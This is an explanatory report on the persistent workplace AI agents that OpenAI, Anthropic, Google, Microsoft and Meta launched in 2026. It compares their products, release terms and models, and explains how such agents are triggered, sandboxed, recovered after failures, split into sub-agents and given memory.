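# AI developers' competing workplace agents: how they run, how they are sold and who oversees them

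## What a workplace agent is and how chatbots became one

A workplace agent is software that uses an AI language model to carry out office tasks on a firm's behalf, such as reading mail, updating records and writing to customers. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude answer when a person writes to them, then stop. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta turned their chat assistants into agents that keep working after the person has left. Most of these companies marketed their agents to firms and professionals. Meta marketed its agent to consumers first, though it had a version for small businesses within weeks, as Hale (2026) reported in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*.

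When OpenAI released its first agent in January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as AI systems that work independently: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." The programmer Simon Willison, who recorded the definition, called the term "agent" notoriously vague. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, also noted how closely the product resembled a demo that Anthropic had shown the previous October. Under Altman's definition, a person still starts every task. By September 2026, OpenAI was selling agents called dots, which its *Introducing dots* described as "always-on". The term *persistent agent* reflects this change and means an AI system that holds a goal and memory over time and can start or continue work without a new prompt (a message typed by the user). Such a system has five properties.

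1. It holds a goal. "Get our invoices paid on time" stays in force after any one reminder has gone out.
2. It keeps memory from one piece of work to the next. Google's Gemini agent stores what it is doing now, facts, ways of doing things and past events in separate layers, according to VentureBeat's *Google launches its Gemini Agent for Workspace* (2026).
3. It has a computer to work on, often one in the developer's data centre, so that the job goes on when the user shuts the laptop.
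4. It acts through connected accounts, such as the firm's email or its sales database.
5. It can start work itself. Anthropic's Claude Tag follows the conversations in Slack, the office messaging service, and raises updates and tasks nobody asked it about, as Constantin (2026) described in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*.

Plenty of older software has two or three of these, but combining them all makes oversight hard. An agent with no connected accounts can do little more harm than writing a bad document, and an agent that never starts by itself at least runs with someone nearby.

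### One late invoice

Suppose a customer owes a small design studio $4,000 and is two weeks late. An employee using a chatbot has to notice the missed payment, type in the details and ask for a polite reminder. The chatbot writes the reminder, but the employee has to paste it into an email, send it and notice if the customer still doesn't pay.

With a scheduled script, nobody has to notice that a task is due. A programmer writes a rule once, for example to check every morning at eight for invoices more than fourteen days late and send the standard letter. The script has access to the accounts and can run for years with nobody present, but it cannot handle a case that the programmer left out. If a customer wrote yesterday to explain that the invoice carries the wrong order number, the script still sends the standard letter.

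Operator, the agent OpenAI released in January 2025, could have read the customer's message, because it worked a web browser by looking at the page, typing and clicking. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user had to stay to enter passwords, supervise closely while Operator was on an email site, and approve each message before it was sent. The employee would therefore have to watch an errand that would have taken three minutes by hand, and once it ended, nothing would check whether the money arrived.

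A persistent agent finds the late invoice during a regular check, reads the complaint about the order number, prepares a corrected invoice and asks an employee to approve it. A few days later it looks for the payment. Anthropic's Claude Duet comes close to this. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, gives unpaid invoices as an example of what the app looks for in connected accounts. Duet drafts the reminders without a prompt and messages the user when it has finished or needs a decision.

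Duet is more like the script than the marketing suggests. Shao reports that Duet checks its accounts only every few hours, because continual checking would use up the subscriber's allowance much faster, so a timer largely determines when it starts work. The script then applies a fixed rule, whereas Duet's language model reads whatever it finds and produces a next step to suit. This lets Duet deal with the wrong order number, but it also makes its mistakes harder to predict.

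### How a text generator sends an email

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that takes in text and produces text. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers commonly charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once.

A model cannot open a file or send anything by itself. It acts through *tool calls*. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting each one. When the model outputs a request, such as a mailbox search for "invoice 1042", ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another request or a final answer. An agent is this loop, which may repeat hundreds of times in a long job. The loop runs without human involvement unless someone programs it to stop for a person.

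Many of the tools are *connectors*, software that lets an agent read from or act in another application. A connector may let an agent read but not act. In July 2025, a ChatGPT connector to Gmail could summarise an inbox, but the user had to log in through the agent's browser before the agent could take action on the site, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

A *sandbox* is a sealed-off computer, usually a virtual one, where an agent can run code and handle files without affecting anything else. VentureBeat reports that Google runs every Gemini agent job in a temporary sandbox isolated from the company's network. The sandbox limits the damage from a faulty script or a deleted file, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending a wrong email through a connector, and a sent email can't be recalled. Google therefore puts a separate filter on outgoing tool calls.

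Three parties have a stake in what the agent does. The *developer* is the company that builds and sells it, which for Duet is Anthropic. The *deploying firm* is the organisation that uses it, here the design studio. The *outside party* is anyone else the agent affects, here the customer, who has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that software wrote the reminder. The company that sells the agent does not always make the model that produces each step. Since 9 December 2026, for example, a firm's administrators have been able to run Google's agent on Anthropic's Claude models.

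### From Clippy to Cowork

Software companies have promised an assistant of this kind for decades. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, lists the failures: Apple's Knowledge Navigator, which was only ever a concept video, then Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana. Siegler thinks they usually failed because the technology worked in a demo or two but broke nearly everywhere else. Writing on 1 September 2026, a week before the autumn launches began, Siegler said only that this time "may" be different.

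OpenAI released its agent Operator on 23 January 2025 for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. It was a research preview, an early version that the developer is still changing. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the company had trained the underlying model to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen, so Operator needed no special connection to a website. The demos showed it buying concert tickets and ordering groceries, which people could already do easily without an agent, as Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI said Operator struggled with calendars and slideshows, which limited its use for office work.

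On 17 July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator and deep research, its tool for compiling long reports, into ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the agent's tools, including a remote browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. Users could schedule a finished task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday, which was a small first step towards unprompted work. But sending an email still required the user's active oversight, and subscribers on the cheaper paid plans got 40 messages a month, too few to run a department's work.

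The next push came from outside the big developers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published a free, open-source agent called Warelay on 24 November 2025. It was renamed several times, once because of a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, sends its text to an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps like Signal and Telegram. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It needed sweeping access to its owner's accounts, and security researchers objected from the start. Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI. Siegler believes OpenClaw prompted the large companies to return to personal agents.

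Anthropic's workplace agent grew out of Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a computer. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), customers soon began using Claude Code for almost everything else as well. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), Willison writes that he had long considered it a general agent in disguise. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released on 12 January 2026, uses the same technology with a simpler interface. The user gives Claude access to a folder and queues up tasks, which Anthropic likens to "leaving messages for a coworker". Cowork was first available to subscribers to the expensive Max plan on Macs. It reached the Pro plan on 16 January, business plans on 23 January and Windows on 10 February, still as a research preview.

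Anthropic's Cowork plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work set off a sharp fall in US and European software and professional-services shares, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026). Microsoft unveiled Copilot Cowork shortly afterwards. OpenAI offered firms "workspace agents" in a research preview that was free until 6 May. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes one template that researched incoming sales leads, drafted the follow-up emails and updated the customer database.

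### What made long unattended runs practical

Small error rates add up over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the job, it will finish a hundred-step job about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish about 90 percent of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed, but it explains why a modest gain in reliability can turn an agent that needs watching into one that a user can leave alone. In July 2025, tasks took OpenAI's agent between five minutes and a little over an hour, and its engineers expected it to do multi-day work as reliability improved, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI engineers demo ChatGPT Agent handling multi-step tasks* (2025).

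Outside the demo, runs could be much shorter. When Ars Technica journalists tried the agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser that year, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes (*OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, 2026). ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, can work on a project for hours.

Better models account for part of the difference. Another part comes from building workplace agents on coding agents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), ChatGPT Work is built with the technology of Codex, the company's coding agent, and it breaks a project into smaller steps and completes them independently. An agent that writes code can check three hundred invoices with one short program, while Operator would have had to click through three hundred pages and could have made an error on any of them.

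The rest is plumbing, though the plumbing matters a good deal. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI opened a public beta of its Agents API, which lets other companies' programmers build agents on its systems. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, lists the main pieces:

- Durable sessions keep a job's state, so that work can continue across separate exchanges with the user.
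- Context compaction condenses the record of a long job when it threatens to exceed what the model can take in. The price is that a condensed record can lose a detail, such as the customer's remark about the order number.
- Recovery picks the job up again after a failure.

ChatGPT agent already had a remote computer in 2025, so hosting alone only partly explains what changed in 2026. The 2026 products added continuity. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) highlights this in dots, which retain context and keep working over time. Model routing, the automatic choice of a model for each step, also made long jobs cheaper. The Gemini agent sends routine steps to cheaper models and saves the stronger one for complex work.

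### Launches from June to December 2026

Google announced its agent before most customers could use it. In October the agent was in private preview for selected enterprise customers, and Google gave no date for anyone else (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini can now build its own mini agents*). Google rolled it out worldwide two months later, when its chief executive announced it to businesses in *Bringing the Gemini agent to businesses everywhere* (Pichai, 2026). OpenAI's Presence was an enterprise product from the start, introduced for agents that take approved actions in company systems and escalate what they cannot settle (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic opened Duet to individual subscribers first, under the terms in *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026).

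| Date in 2026 | Launch | Status at that date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Anthropic's Claude Tag | Research preview for Team and Enterprise plans | Constantin |
| 9 July | OpenAI's ChatGPT Work | Rollout begins with Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans | Geo News |
| 22 July | OpenAI Presence | Announced for enterprises | OpenAI |
| By 1 September | Grok Bot, from SpaceXAI | Beta | Siegler |
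| 8 September | Meta's Muse | Launched to consumers | Shao |
| 10 September | OpenAI's Agents API | Public beta | OpenAI |
| September | Claude's chat and Cowork combined | Update to Claude | Shao |
| 29 September | OpenAI's dots | Launched in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 30 September | Meta's Muse for Small Business | Launched | Hale |
| October | Google's Gemini agent | Private preview | Gangwar |
| 21 October | Anthropic's Claude Duet | Research preview by waitlist, US Pro and Max plans | Anthropic |
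| 9 December | Gemini agent, with specialised "minis" | Phased global rollout | VentureBeat |

The date given for Duet is when its waitlist opened. Anthropic built the app for professionals and small-business owners with invoices and payroll to manage, but customers on its Team and Enterprise plans would have to wait for access, Shao reported.

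## The competing products

By December 2026 a firm looking for a workplace agent could choose among about a dozen products, five of them from OpenAI. Buyers could not tell what "Dots", "minis" and "Duet" did from their names, and Anthropic and Microsoft both sold a product called Cowork.

A product in *private preview* is open only to customers the developer has selected, while a *beta* or *research preview* is usually open to more people. *General availability* means anyone on the named plans can use the product, although a phased rollout can take weeks to reach a particular customer.

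### OpenAI

ChatGPT Work takes a user's goal, collects information from connected apps and produces a finished spreadsheet, slide deck, document or small web app. OpenAI already had reason to think office workers wanted this, because more than 1 million of the 5 million weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, were using it for something other than software. At the July launch, OpenAI suggested that users start with a task they know well, such as explaining why a month's spending missed its budget. This is good advice because someone who has done the analysis by hand can tell when the agent gets it wrong.

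Work can also start without a new prompt, but only if the user has set it up beforehand to repeat a task on a schedule, watch for changes, or respond to an event. It might update a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), plug-ins have been able to supply such triggers since 29 September, for example when new information appears in a channel the user has chosen.

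People use Work in a browser, on a phone or in the desktop app. In the desktop app, they choose between Chat, for quick questions, and Work, for completing whole tasks, as OpenAI (2026) explained to its Business customers. Users can continue cloud conversations from their phone on their laptop, while local ones stay on the computer. The desktop app can do the most. It can open local files, browse the web in a built-in browser, and click and type in the user's other programs in the background. With these features in place, OpenAI said it would begin retiring Atlas, its separate browser.

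In July, Work ran on the GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, so a firm that tested Work in summer could be using quite a different agent under the same name by autumn. Workspace owners on the Enterprise and Edu plans, which are for large organisations and education, could decide whether their people got GPT-6.1 Sol.

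OpenAI released Work without a preview label. Plus and Business customers were due to get it on the web and on phones a few days after customers on the first plans. The desktop version was released on every plan, including the free one.

During the autumn OpenAI also began to offer its own tools for the documents that Work produces and edits. Space, which it introduced on 29 September, gives a project a shared area for files and pages. A meetings plug-in, in beta, takes notes that ChatGPT can use to update a plan or draft a follow-up. Slides, which began rolling out on 16 October, lets colleagues edit a deck together, present it from ChatGPT and export it to PowerPoint or Google Slides. A team with access to all three could take a project from meeting to presentation without opening Microsoft's or Google's software.

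**Workspace agents** are for teams. One person builds an agent for a recurring process, such as preparing a report, and colleagues use it in ChatGPT or Slack and improve it over time. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents them as an evolution of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users could already build. Workspace agents run in the cloud on Codex technology, and the builder can limit which actions an agent takes in each app. OpenAI made them generally available to Business, Enterprise and Edu customers on 22 May (OpenAI, 2026).

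**Presence** handles voice and chat conversations. A company picks one job, such as resolving billing problems, supporting insurance claims or dealing with employees' IT requests. OpenAI's engineers help build an agent with only the knowledge and system access the job requires. The company decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. Before launch, the company can run simulated conversations to check that the agent reaches the right outcome and follows policy. After launch, Codex examines conversations that went badly and proposes changes, which staff test before approving.

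OpenAI uses Presence on its own English-language phone support line. It reports that the agent resolves 75 percent of incoming issues without human help, and that Codex's proposed changes cut handovers to staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. These are good results, but they come from a company answering questions about its own product. In July there was less evidence from other firms. OpenAI called Presence "proven in leading enterprises", but of the three customers it described, the bank BBVA was exploring voice support in Mexico, SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese, and IAG was exploring support during events such as severe weather.

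Presence is in "limited general availability". Only eligible enterprise customers can get it, and they cannot sign up online. OpenAI's engineers or selected outside firms must lead the installation.

**Dots** come closest to this report's definition of a persistent agent. The owner gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking, and the dot keeps working between conversations. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, but it has read-only access to the connected apps while it does so. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating a software bug as soon as someone reports it in Slack.

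An owner can write to or call a dot in ChatGPT, or reach it through Slack and Microsoft Teams. The context carries over, so the owner can move a project from a private conversation to a team channel without briefing the dot again. On 28 October OpenAI began a beta of text messaging for Pro subscribers in the United States, in which a dot can exchange texts only with its owner.

OpenAI's dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch. Each dot has its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to see what it is doing. With permission, a dot can also work directly on the owner's laptop. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

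On 29 September OpenAI began offering dots to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said the rollout was limited because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because starting small would help OpenAI learn how people use it. On 2 December the company added dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge, which it attributed to more efficient models. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists dots as available worldwide on the Plus, Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium plans.

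The same announcement changed the default for large companies. In September dots were an optional beta on Enterprise that an administrator had to turn on, but by December they were on unless an administrator turned them off. This matters more for oversight than the new subscribers do, because a firm can now have persistent agents without anyone having decided to adopt them.

OpenAI sells the ordinary dot for both home and work. The company's December examples include noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill, starting a refund request for a television that has dropped in price, and looking for leads for a small business. **Specialist dots** are for employers only. The employer sets up each one for a single defined job and gives it its own identity and credentials. Riley reports that OpenAI had tested them internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing.

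As of September, specialist dots were only in preview. Customers start with small pilots in which OpenAI engineers help define each agent's responsibilities. This seems very similar to Presence, but the published examples suggest that Presence is for talking to customers or employees in real time, while specialist dots do background work.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has fewer agents than OpenAI, and its main product is now simply Claude. Cowork began as a separate way to give Claude a folder and a queue of tasks, but Anthropic merged it with chat in September. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced the change for the Pro and Max plans, and Enterprise followed in October. Users can now ask a question or hand over a long task in the same place, whereas OpenAI's desktop app still has separate settings for Chat and Work. Anthropic's design spares people a choice they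 may not understand, but it may also make it harder to predict whether a request will produce a quick answer or an hour of work.

In October Anthropic's product menu still listed the old name, Claude Cowork, next to Claude Code, Claude Duet and Claude Tag. The company has no office suite of its own, so it also offers versions of Claude for Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and the Chrome browser.

Claude Tag, the agent that follows conversations in Slack, is more like a colleague than a private assistant because several people share the conversations it works in.

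**Claude Duet** is the private assistant, a separate app in which the user and the agent exchange messages in one continuous thread. Duet sends a briefing each morning, drafts the next steps, and then stays quiet until something needs the user's attention. It also takes on larger jobs, such as building a dashboard. The user's memory, apps and *skills* (reusable instructions for specific tasks) carry over from the main Claude app.

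Anthropic's *Claude Duet* gives the example of a fictional café business that is about to open a branch in Chicago. The morning briefing covers a job candidate whose other offer expires at six, a customer's changes to a $410,000 contract renewal, and 27 wrong delivery orders for which Duet has drafted refunds. Duet has also filled in the county's health permit form, and the owner approves the $640 fee through Link, a payment service. When the owner asks Duet to send a slide deck to an investor, it drafts the email and asks before sending it.

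This is an advertisement, so it isn't evidence that Duet can do all this reliably, but it does show which decisions Anthropic expects the owner to keep. Duet drafts the refunds and fills in the permit form unprompted, but waits for approval before paying the fee or emailing the investor. After the payment, though, it tells the owner that it has already asked the county for an inspection date, so it doesn't hold back every outgoing message. To write that briefing, Duet needs access to the company's recruitment, contract, order and fundraising records.

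Duet ran on the Claude Opus 5.5 model in October and worked with more than 6,000 connectors and plug-ins, including Gmail, Slack, Shopify and the accounting program QuickBooks. Anthropic counts connectors and plug-ins while OpenAI counts apps, and neither total distinguishes software the agent can change from software it can only read, so Duet's figure doesn't show that it can reach more software than a dot can.

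*Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents Duet as a response to two rivals already on the market. Duet was the hardest of the three to get in October because it had a waitlist for US subscribers.

### Google

Google sells one general agent and lets customers create smaller ones around it. The Gemini agent answers questions, does office work and writes code, all from a single text box. Google first showed it on 8 October and began the worldwide rollout on 9 December.

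The agent works with the programs in Google Workspace, the company's office suite. mobiFlip's *Google Workspace* (2026) lists Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Calendar, and gives organising a customer meeting as an example of a job the agent can do across several of them. This gives Google an advantage with firms that already keep their mail and documents in Workspace, but firms can also connect the agent to Microsoft 365, Slack and Salesforce, the sales-management service.

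The smaller agents, called *minis*, come in personal and team versions. *Google Gemini Minis* (Schock, 2026) describes a personal mini as an extension of the user's own Gemini agent. It uses the user's existing credentials, sees only the data the user releases to it and communicates only with that user. It is meant to split a large project into parts that can proceed at the same time. For a product launch, for example, one mini could collect prices while another drafted the customer letter.

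A team mini acts as a shared colleague and passes work between several people and systems. In the late-invoice example, it could receive the customer's complaint about the order number, get the correct number from the sales team and send a corrected invoice to whoever approves it. A personal mini could not do that by itself, because it is in contact only with its user.

Accounts differ on which minis get their own email address. Schock, whose article was produced with AI assistance, says every mini gets an address and a Drive account. *Google Gemini Agent and Minis Roll Out to Workspace* (Quintet, 2026) mentions addresses only for team minis. Quintet's version fits better with the rest of the description, since an assistant that communicates with one person has little use for a public address.

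Google designed the agent around its Gemini 4 Neon model, with the cheaper Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen handling routine steps. Administrators can choose Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's models would enter preview inside the agent a week after the rollout began. A company could therefore use Google's agent without using Google's best model for the difficult steps.

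Gangwar reports that the rollout covers organisations of every size, though they may not all have had the agent on 9 December. KBY Technologies' *Gemini Agent for Google Workspace* quotes Google as promising it to existing Workspace customers "over the coming weeks", along with a new console where administrators can manage agents or switch off access. Schock reports that Google had not given a starting date for Germany.

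### Microsoft and Meta

By the time of its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft's own range included Copilot Home, Copilot Cowork and Autopilot.

Rivals' agents also work with Microsoft's software, because so much office work is done in it. People can reach a dot in Teams. ChatGPT Work collects information from Teams and SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and can open Microsoft 365 files. Duet and the Gemini agent connect to Microsoft 365. Microsoft is also working with OpenAI so that customers can manage specialist dots through Agent 365, its system for supervising agents. A firm that chooses another developer's agents may therefore still depend on Microsoft to run them.

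Meta's Muse, the consumer rival, runs on a dedicated cloud computer, as a dot does. Riley reports that most uses are free, with subscriptions for heavier users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people had used it, according to Fortune. The small-business version of Muse competes most directly with Duet, which is also for owners who do their own invoices.

### How the products differ

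The table compares the workplace agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists the latest models and release terms each company had announced by the date shown.

| Product | Main job | Where people use it | What it runs on | Who can get it, and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | Turns a request into finished documents | Web, phone, desktop app | GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models (October) | Every plan on desktop; paid plans on web and phone; released July |
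| Workspace agents | Repeat a team's process | ChatGPT, Slack | Codex technology in the cloud | Business, Enterprise and Edu; generally available since 22 May |
| Presence | Answers customers or staff on one subject | Voice and chat | OpenAI models | Eligible enterprises; limited general availability since 22 July |
| Dots | Ongoing work for one owner | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; texting in beta | GPT-6 Astra (September) and a cloud computer | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise; expanded 2 December |
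| Specialist dots | One defined job for an employer | The employer's systems | OpenAI models | Pilot customers; preview in September |
| Claude, with Cowork | Questions and longer tasks | Claude apps | Claude models | Pro and Max from September, Enterprise from October |
| Claude Tag | Follows a team's conversations and raises tasks | Slack | Claude models | Team and Enterprise; research preview in June |
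| Claude Duet | Watches accounts and prepares next steps for one owner | Its own app | Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | US Pro and Max by waitlist; research preview in October |
| Gemini agent | Office work, questions and code | Google Workspace | Gemini 4 models, or Claude by opt-in | Organisations of every size; phased rollout from 9 December |
| Personal minis | Parts of one user's project | Google Workspace | The Gemini agent | Same rollout |
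| Team minis | Handovers between people and systems | Google Workspace and email | The Gemini agent | Same rollout |

Many of the features in the table will probably converge, since each company can copy a Slack connection or a morning briefing. The choice between a personal helper and a shared colleague is more fundamental. Dots, Duet and personal minis each work for one person and draw on that person's accounts. If the customer with the late invoice complained to somebody else at the design studio, the owner's agent might miss the message and send the reminder anyway. A team mini or a workspace agent would be more likely to see it. But a shared agent takes requests from several people who may want different things, so somebody has to decide whose instructions it should follow.

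Firms also have to choose between one agent for everything and a specialist for each job. A general agent is quick to adopt, and employees will find uses for it that no manager thought of, but nobody can test all of those uses in advance. A company that buys Presence for billing questions can write down what a correct answer looks like and run hundreds of practice conversations before the agent talks to a customer. This takes engineers' time, and the company has to repeat much of the work for the next job. OpenAI sells both kinds, which suggests that it doesn't expect either to replace the other soon.

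Google differs most from the other two in letting customers choose the model. OpenAI and Anthropic build their agents on their own models, so a customer who prefers a rival's model has to change agents, reconnect the accounts and rebuild the agent's memory of the business. An administrator of the Gemini agent can change the model and keep the connected accounts and memory. The new model still needs testing, because Google optimised the agent for Neon, and a Claude model working through Google's tools may not perform as it does in Anthropic's own app.

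## How an agent keeps working without a prompt

When someone at OpenAI reports a software bug in Slack, the company's own dots start investigating without being asked. Like the language model behind a chatbot, the one behind a dot produces text only when software gives it text, and then it stops. The software around the model starts the job, provides a computer, stores the progress and restarts everything after an interruption.

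### What starts a job

The simplest trigger is a message. When a colleague tags Claude in Slack with a request, Claude Tag breaks the task into stages and works through them, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Schedules and changes in connected apps can also start a job, as they do for ChatGPT Work. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* explains that Claude Tag also accepts standing instructions to watch a channel and flag anything urgent.

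An agent can also look for work itself. Software still has to start the model, but with instructions to find something useful rather than do a specific task. If a firm switches on what Anthropic calls "ambient" behaviour, Claude Tag follows up on Slack threads that went quiet before the problem was solved. A dot with no task does something similar, with read-only access to its owner's apps.

Claude Tag can also schedule tasks for itself and pursue a project over hours or days, so a request on Monday can lead to a run on Thursday that no person scheduled. Administrators can find these runs in Anthropic's audit view, which lists every scheduled and one-time task across the organisation.

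"Always-on" agents are idle much of the time. They work in bursts and then wait for a reply or another trigger, so a firm that reserves a computer for each one pays for processors it often isn't using, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Google Cloud can suspend an idle agent and resume it within seconds when a request arrives.

### One bug report, step by step

Riley documents how the bug investigation starts, along with several features that all dots share. The rest of the table is based on how other agents work.

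| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone reports a bug in OpenAI's Slack | Documented for this case |
| Start | The dots begin investigating right away | Documented for this case |
| Plan | The model lists possible causes and what to check first | Inferred |
| Tool calls | The dot reads the code and tries to reproduce the bug on its cloud computer | The computer is documented for all dots; these actions are inferred |
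| Delegation | Sub-agents each examine one possible cause | Inferred |
| Check | The dot tries a fix and repeats the action that failed | Inferred |
| Report | The dot sends progress updates and questions | Documented for all dots |
| Storage | The dot keeps what it learned from feedback | Documented for all dots; a note about this bug is inferred |

The inferred steps are ordinary work for a coding agent, so they are probably close to what happens. But Riley's account includes no results. A dot that starts immediately and traces a fault to the wrong piece of code could waste more of an engineer's time than it saves.

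The plan is usually a text list of steps, which the model writes, rereads as the job proceeds and changes when a step turns up something unexpected. Claude Tag makes part of this visible by posting a checklist in Slack and updating it as it works, according to *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026).

### Where the work runs

Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents originally put everything in one container, a sealed-off environment that shares its host computer's operating system. The container held the agent's files, the session log and the *harness*, the program that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. If the container failed, the session disappeared, so one failure could erase all the work done on a long task, as AI Engineer (2026) noted in its write-up of a talk on the redesign.

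Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the new version, which runs the harness outside the sandbox and stores the log separately from both. Recovery then takes three steps.

1. While the agent works, the harness writes each event to the log.
2. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to Claude as an unsuccessful tool call. Claude can try again, and the service then sets up a fresh sandbox.
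3. If the harness fails, a new one loads the log and carries on from the last event.

The new design also made agents respond faster, because a session no longer has to wait for a container that it may never use. The median delay before the first output fell by about 60 percent, and the 95th-percentile delay fell by more than 90 percent.

Google separates the same parts. Its Agent Compute Engine gives every session a *micro-VM*, a small virtual computer with its own operating system, and keeps the harness outside, according to Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026), an AI-written summary of the October announcement. A micro-VM isolates an agent more strongly than an ordinary container because neighbouring agents don't share an operating system, but each separate system uses memory and processing power. In one Google test of agents in micro-VMs, a standard server reached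 its limit at 61 OpenClaw agents, IT Brief New Zealand reported. This overhead matters because Google built the system to run hundreds of millions of agents, according to Venkatapathy and Jnagal's *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (2026).

A temporary computer can reuse work saved from earlier runs. On Google's developer platform, software that an agent installs stays in a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the environment that later runs can reuse, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Saved state also lets an agent wait for people. Google Cloud built its Agent Executor to resume after an outage or a pause for human confirmation, so a job that needs approval on Friday evening can continue on Monday.

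Even a good log can miss an action completed just before a crash. If an agent emails a corrected invoice and the harness crashes before recording it, the new harness has no record of the email and may send it again. Programmers often solve this problem by giving each action a unique number, which lets the receiving system reject a repeat. A payment service can do this, but an ordinary email inbox will accept both invoices.

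### Splitting the work among sub-agents

A *sub-agent* is another run of a model that handles one part of a job and returns its conclusions to the main agent. In the bug investigation, one sub-agent could search recent code changes while another read the server's error records. The work goes faster, and the main agent doesn't have to read everything the sub-agents read.

The main agent also doesn't see the evidence behind a sub-agent's report. If a sub-agent reports that recent code changes are irrelevant but doesn't mention that its search covered only two days, the main agent may rule them out. It can request more detail, but only if it infers that something is missing.

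Coordinating several sandboxes is harder for a model than working in one. Anthropic started with a single container partly because earlier models couldn't manage more. Its current design lets Claude choose among several environments and lets one agent pass an environment to another. Google handles handovers between agents partly through shared memory. Its Gemini agent keeps one set of memories and context across all its sub-agents, according to Dotson (2026), in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*. This avoids repeated briefings, but one wrong memory can mislead several sub-agents.

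### What the agent remembers

A language model doesn't remember yesterday's job. Software stores notes and adds the relevant ones to the text that the model reads today. VentureBeat calls the four layers of the Gemini agent's memory session, semantic, procedural and episodic. In a bug investigation, the usual meanings of those words would divide the notes as follows:

- Session memory covers the current job, such as the error message and the files already examined.
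- Semantic memory holds facts, such as which team looks after the payments page.
- Procedural memory holds methods, such as the steps for reproducing a payment error.
- Episodic memory records past events, for example that an expired certificate caused the same error in March.

Procedural memory is perhaps the most useful of these for office work, because firms repeat so many of the same tasks. Dotson reports that Google's customers can ask an agent to turn a task into a reusable skill and then publish it to a registry for the whole company.

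Anthropic's legal team built a procedure more gradually. Molly Villagra, one of its lawyers, set up a Slack channel where Claude reviews marketing material before a lawyer sees it. In one review, Claude flagged three points and settled one itself a few minutes later from internal documents. Villagra told it to try to verify such points itself in future, and Claude added this to its instructions. Every Friday, Claude now reviews the lawyers' feedback from the week and proposes changes to the shared instructions for Villagra's approval. Without this check, a misunderstanding in one review could become a rule for all later ones.

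A long job can also fill the *context window*, the text a model can take in at once. The harness then has to delete old tool results or compact the record. Anthropic warns that doing this irreversibly can cause failures, because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter.

Its remedy is to keep the whole log outside the context window and let Claude fetch parts of it, such as the events just before a particular action. This preserves the detail, but Claude may still fail to look for it, because a summary doesn't show which details it left out.

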